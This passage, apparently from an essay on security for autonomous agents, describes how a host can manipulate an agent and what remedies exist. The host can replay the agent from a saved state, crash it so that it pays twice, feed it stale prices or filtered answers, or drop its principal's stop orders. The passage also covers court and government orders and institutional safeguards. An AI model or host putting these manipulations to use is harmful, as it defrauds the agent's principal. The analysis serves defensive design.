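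A counter stops this attack only if the agent increments it before answering. If the agent increments it at the end of a conversation, the host can cut the power after each refusal and restart the agent from a saved state that still matches the counter. An agent that counts every attempt could refuse all further requests after three, which limits the host's chance of success to about 6%. If it allows three attempts a day, the host reaches 100 attempts in 34 days, but the agent remembers them and can warn the investor.

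Developers have mostly treated rewinding as a convenience. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and criticises the literature for overlooking that a restored agent may regain permissions it has already used up. Zheng and colleagues examined 12 widely used agent frameworks and found none that ensures an agent carries out an outside action exactly once. An outsider can exploit this. If a payee also runs a service that the agent consults, the payee can send a faulty reply that crashes the agent just after it has paid. The framework then automatically restores the agent, which pays again.

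Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action and having a second language model consult the log after each restoration. They had not yet tested this. To protect against a malicious host, the log would have to be out of the host's reach, like the counter.

### False surroundings

An agent receives all its information about the outside world through the host's machine. The host controls the network and often the clock, and in a robot or a warehouse it also controls the sensors. A TEE doesn't change this, because it protects data only after the data enters it.

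If a data source such as an exchange signs each price together with the time, the host can't invent or alter a price. But the host can deliver the price from 10:00 at 10:20, and an agent whose clock the host has set back will take it for the current one. The agent can prevent this by sending a new random number with each request and requiring the exchange to sign it together with the price.

The agent can't tell how long ago the exchange answered. The host can let the answer in, pause the machine for 20 minutes and resume it, and the agent will continue as if no time had passed. A signed answer stamped 10:00 can prove that it is at least 10:00, but nothing that arrives through the host can prove that it isn't later. Somebody outside the host's control therefore has to check the deadline. The agent can include an expiry time of 10:01 and a minimum sale price of 59,000 dollars in its order,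 and the exchange can enforce both. This prevents the host from making the agent trade at an outdated price, though the host can still make it miss the trade.

Using several sources protects an agent against one that gives a false answer, but not fully against a host that chooses which answers reach the agent. Suppose the agent takes the median price from five services and accepts three answers if the others fail to respond. On a quiet day the services might report 59,900, 59,950, 60,000, 60,050 and 60,100 dollars. If the host blocks the two highest, the median falls only from 60,000 to 59,950. On a turbulent day they might report 52,000, 55,000, 60,000, 60,500 and 61,000, and blocking the two highest would lower the median from 60,000 to 55,000. The agent could require all five answers, but then a fault at any one service would stop it.

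A signed statement can also be false. A camera's signature can prove that the camera took a certain picture, but the host can hold a photograph in front of the lens or warm a thermometer with a hand. The attack gets harder if several people own the sensors, and if the sensors measure things that are difficult to fake together, such as the temperature and the electricity use of a cold store.

Many facts have no authority to certify them, such as whether a parcel arrived undamaged, a supplier is about to go bankrupt or a rumour is false. The agent has to rely on people's reports, and a signature on a report shows who made it but not whether it is true.

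It is harder still for an agent to verify that something did not happen. Suppose the investor tells her agent to continue trading until she sends a signed order to stop. The host can drop the order, and the agent can't distinguish this from a day when she sent nothing. She should reverse the rule, so that the agent needs a new signed permission from her every morning and stops if none arrives. Dropping her message would then stop the agent instead of letting it keep trading. But she has to sign a permission every day, and the host can stop the agent on days when she wants it to trade by dropping a single message.

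### Orders that a host has to obey

An honest host can still be compelled. Two orders from 2025 show how far compulsion can reach, both when a company has the data and when it has made itself unable to read it.

The first comes from a lawsuit by the New York Times and other news organisations, which accuse OpenAI of copyright infringement. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the free version of ChatGPT, most paid subscriptions and the interface that other companies' programs use to access the models. OpenAI normally deletes such data within 30 days after a user deletes a chat or a program makes a request. The company, which has an interest in the case, calls the order an overreach.

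OpenAI therefore kept copies of the questions an agent sent through its ordinary interface that summer, including any memory they contained, for longer than the agent's operator had expected. OpenAI was not the agent's host in most of these cases, and neither the operator nor the principal was a party to the lawsuit.

OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. Judge Ona Wang's order of 9 October confirmed this, with some exceptions (Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). OpenAI still has to keep the older data, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and has to keep preserving the output of certain accounts that the parties agreed on (MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025)).

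The dispute over the logs continued in July 2026, when the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting conversations and asked for sanctions (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In August, OpenAI denied that it had violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a decision on their main claims (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

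The order did not affect customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. OpenAI says it never stores their questions or the answers, so it had nothing to preserve. This protection is limited, because OpenAI's computers still process the text in readable form. The company could start storing it if a court ordered it to, and only the scope of this order prevented that.

Apple had gone further with Advanced Data Protection, a feature that keeps the keys to encrypted backups on users' own devices, so Apple can't read the backups even if it receives a lawful request. The British government responded with a *technical capability notice*, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act that requires a company to keep or create the ability to give access. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature for British users. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret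 encryption notice*, considers the withdrawal effectively compliance.

The original demand had also covered users in the United States. Britain dropped it later in 2025 after objections from Washington, then issued a new notice for British users only, which Apple is challenging (Singh, in *Apple vs UK Government*). On 19 November 2026 the court responsible, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, confirmed for the first time that a notice exists (*Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026). It has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and Martin expects the hearing on that question in the first half of 2027.

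Encryption did what Apple had promised, in that nothing suggests Apple handed over backups it couldn't read. But the government didn't need to break it. It could demand that Apple stop offering it, and what limited the first demand was the objection of another government. The same distinction applies to an agent, between data that its host can't read today and a system that somebody can order the host to change tomorrow:

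| Order to the host | Agent on an ordinary server | Agent in a TEE, operator controls updates | Agent in a TEE, outsiders must approve updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the stored memory | Full text | Encrypted data | Encrypted data |
| Install a version that copies the memory | Possible in secret | Possible, but the version's hash changes | Impossible without the approvers |
| Stop offering the protected service | Nothing to withdraw | Possible | Possible |
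| Shut the agent down | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The third column assumes that the operator and the host are the same company, or that the government can give orders to both. A company in both roles can always replace the program, which is the update problem that tee_hee_he's makers faced. Outside approval helps only if the same government can't compel enough of the approvers. Having approvers in several countries makes them harder to compel, though governments can cooperate.

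Unlike a company's promise to inform its customers, attestation can reveal a change to an agent even if the host has to keep silent. The British government refused for almost two years to confirm the notice to Apple, and The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* reports that legal restrictions prevented Apple from giving details of its challenge. If a host is under such an order, the investor's software can still detect that the agent's hash has changed and refuse to send it anything more. This protects only what she hasn't sent yet, because if the new version gets the old keys, it can read the agent's whole memory before she notices.

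The British government compares its powers with a judge's power to authorise the search of a home or a parcel, and says it never has direct access to a company's systems. This may convince someone who has lost savings to a fraudulent agent, but not a principal who fears her own government. Technology can't do much for her, because even if she moves the agent to a host abroad, the government can still order her to hand over her own keys.

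### What law and institutions can do instead

A company that has no technical means of preventing its staff from reading customers' data will check their backgrounds, record who uses which machine and restrict access. Asad and colleagues call such controls administrative rather than cryptographic because they leave the architecture unchanged. For availability, however, they themselves recommend redundancy and contracts. Administrative controls and contracts work mostly by deterring harm and compensating for it, and both require evidence that the host may control.

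*Contracts* can forbid the host to read, delay or copy the agent, and can promise a minimum level of availability. If the host fails to comply, the investor can claim compensation, but it may be much smaller than her loss. Suppose the server costs 100 dollars a month and the contract refunds 10% of the monthly fee after a day's outage. If the investor lost 5,000 dollars because the agent couldn't sell that day, she gets back 10 dollars. A contract that covered the full loss would be expensive, because the cloud company doesn't know whether a customer's agent manages 50,000 dollars or 50 million.

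*Liability* lets a court award damages, also to people who never signed a contract with the host. It deters a calculating host only if

*p* × *D* > *G*,

where *G* is the host's gain, *D* the damages and *p* the probability that the victim can prove the case. If the firm gains 1,500 dollars from an overpriced purchase and the investor can prove one such case in five, the damages must exceed 7,500 dollars. A court that only makes the firm repay her loss of 1,500 leaves cheating profitable on average. Signed records like VeriTrade's raise *p* for false prices and altered answers, but do little for a ten-minute delay that might have been a fault. Damages also don't deter an intruder whom nobody can identify, or a firm with no assets. A host that obeyed a valid court order will probably have a defence.

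*Audits* are better at detecting repeated misconduct than a single act. Suppose the firm improperly pauses the agent on 40 days in a year, and an auditor examines the logs for 12 days chosen at random. The auditor has about a 75% chance of picking at least one of the 40 days. If the firm does this on only one day, the chance is 3%. Both figures assume that the logs are complete and that the auditor recognises a suspicious pause, so somebody other than the firm should keep the logs. After a theft, an audit can establish what happened and perhaps who did it, but it doesn't recover the money.

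*Insurance* can replace stolen money, but it can't make a leaked memory secret again. If an insurer puts the chance of losing the whole 50,000 dollars at 1% a year, it has to charge at least 500 dollars a year, plus its costs and profit. It may also require safeguards, such as spending limits or a data centre it has inspected, which may prevent more harm than the payout repairs. The difficulty is fraud, because an operator could steal the money by making the agent buy overpriced tokens from an accomplice, then let the investor claim it as theft by a stranger. The operator and the investor could also share the proceeds. The insurer would also have to distinguish manipulation by the host from an ordinary bad trade, which even the investor often can't do.

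*Separation of duties* mainly helps prevent harm. One employee administers the servers, a second approves new versions of the agent, and someone else keeps the logs, so a thief needs at least one accomplice. Like joint approval of updates, it fails if one employer can instruct everyone involved. After a theft, it also narrows the list of suspects. This helps the investor more if the log keeper works outside the firm, because otherwise the firm would be investigating itself.
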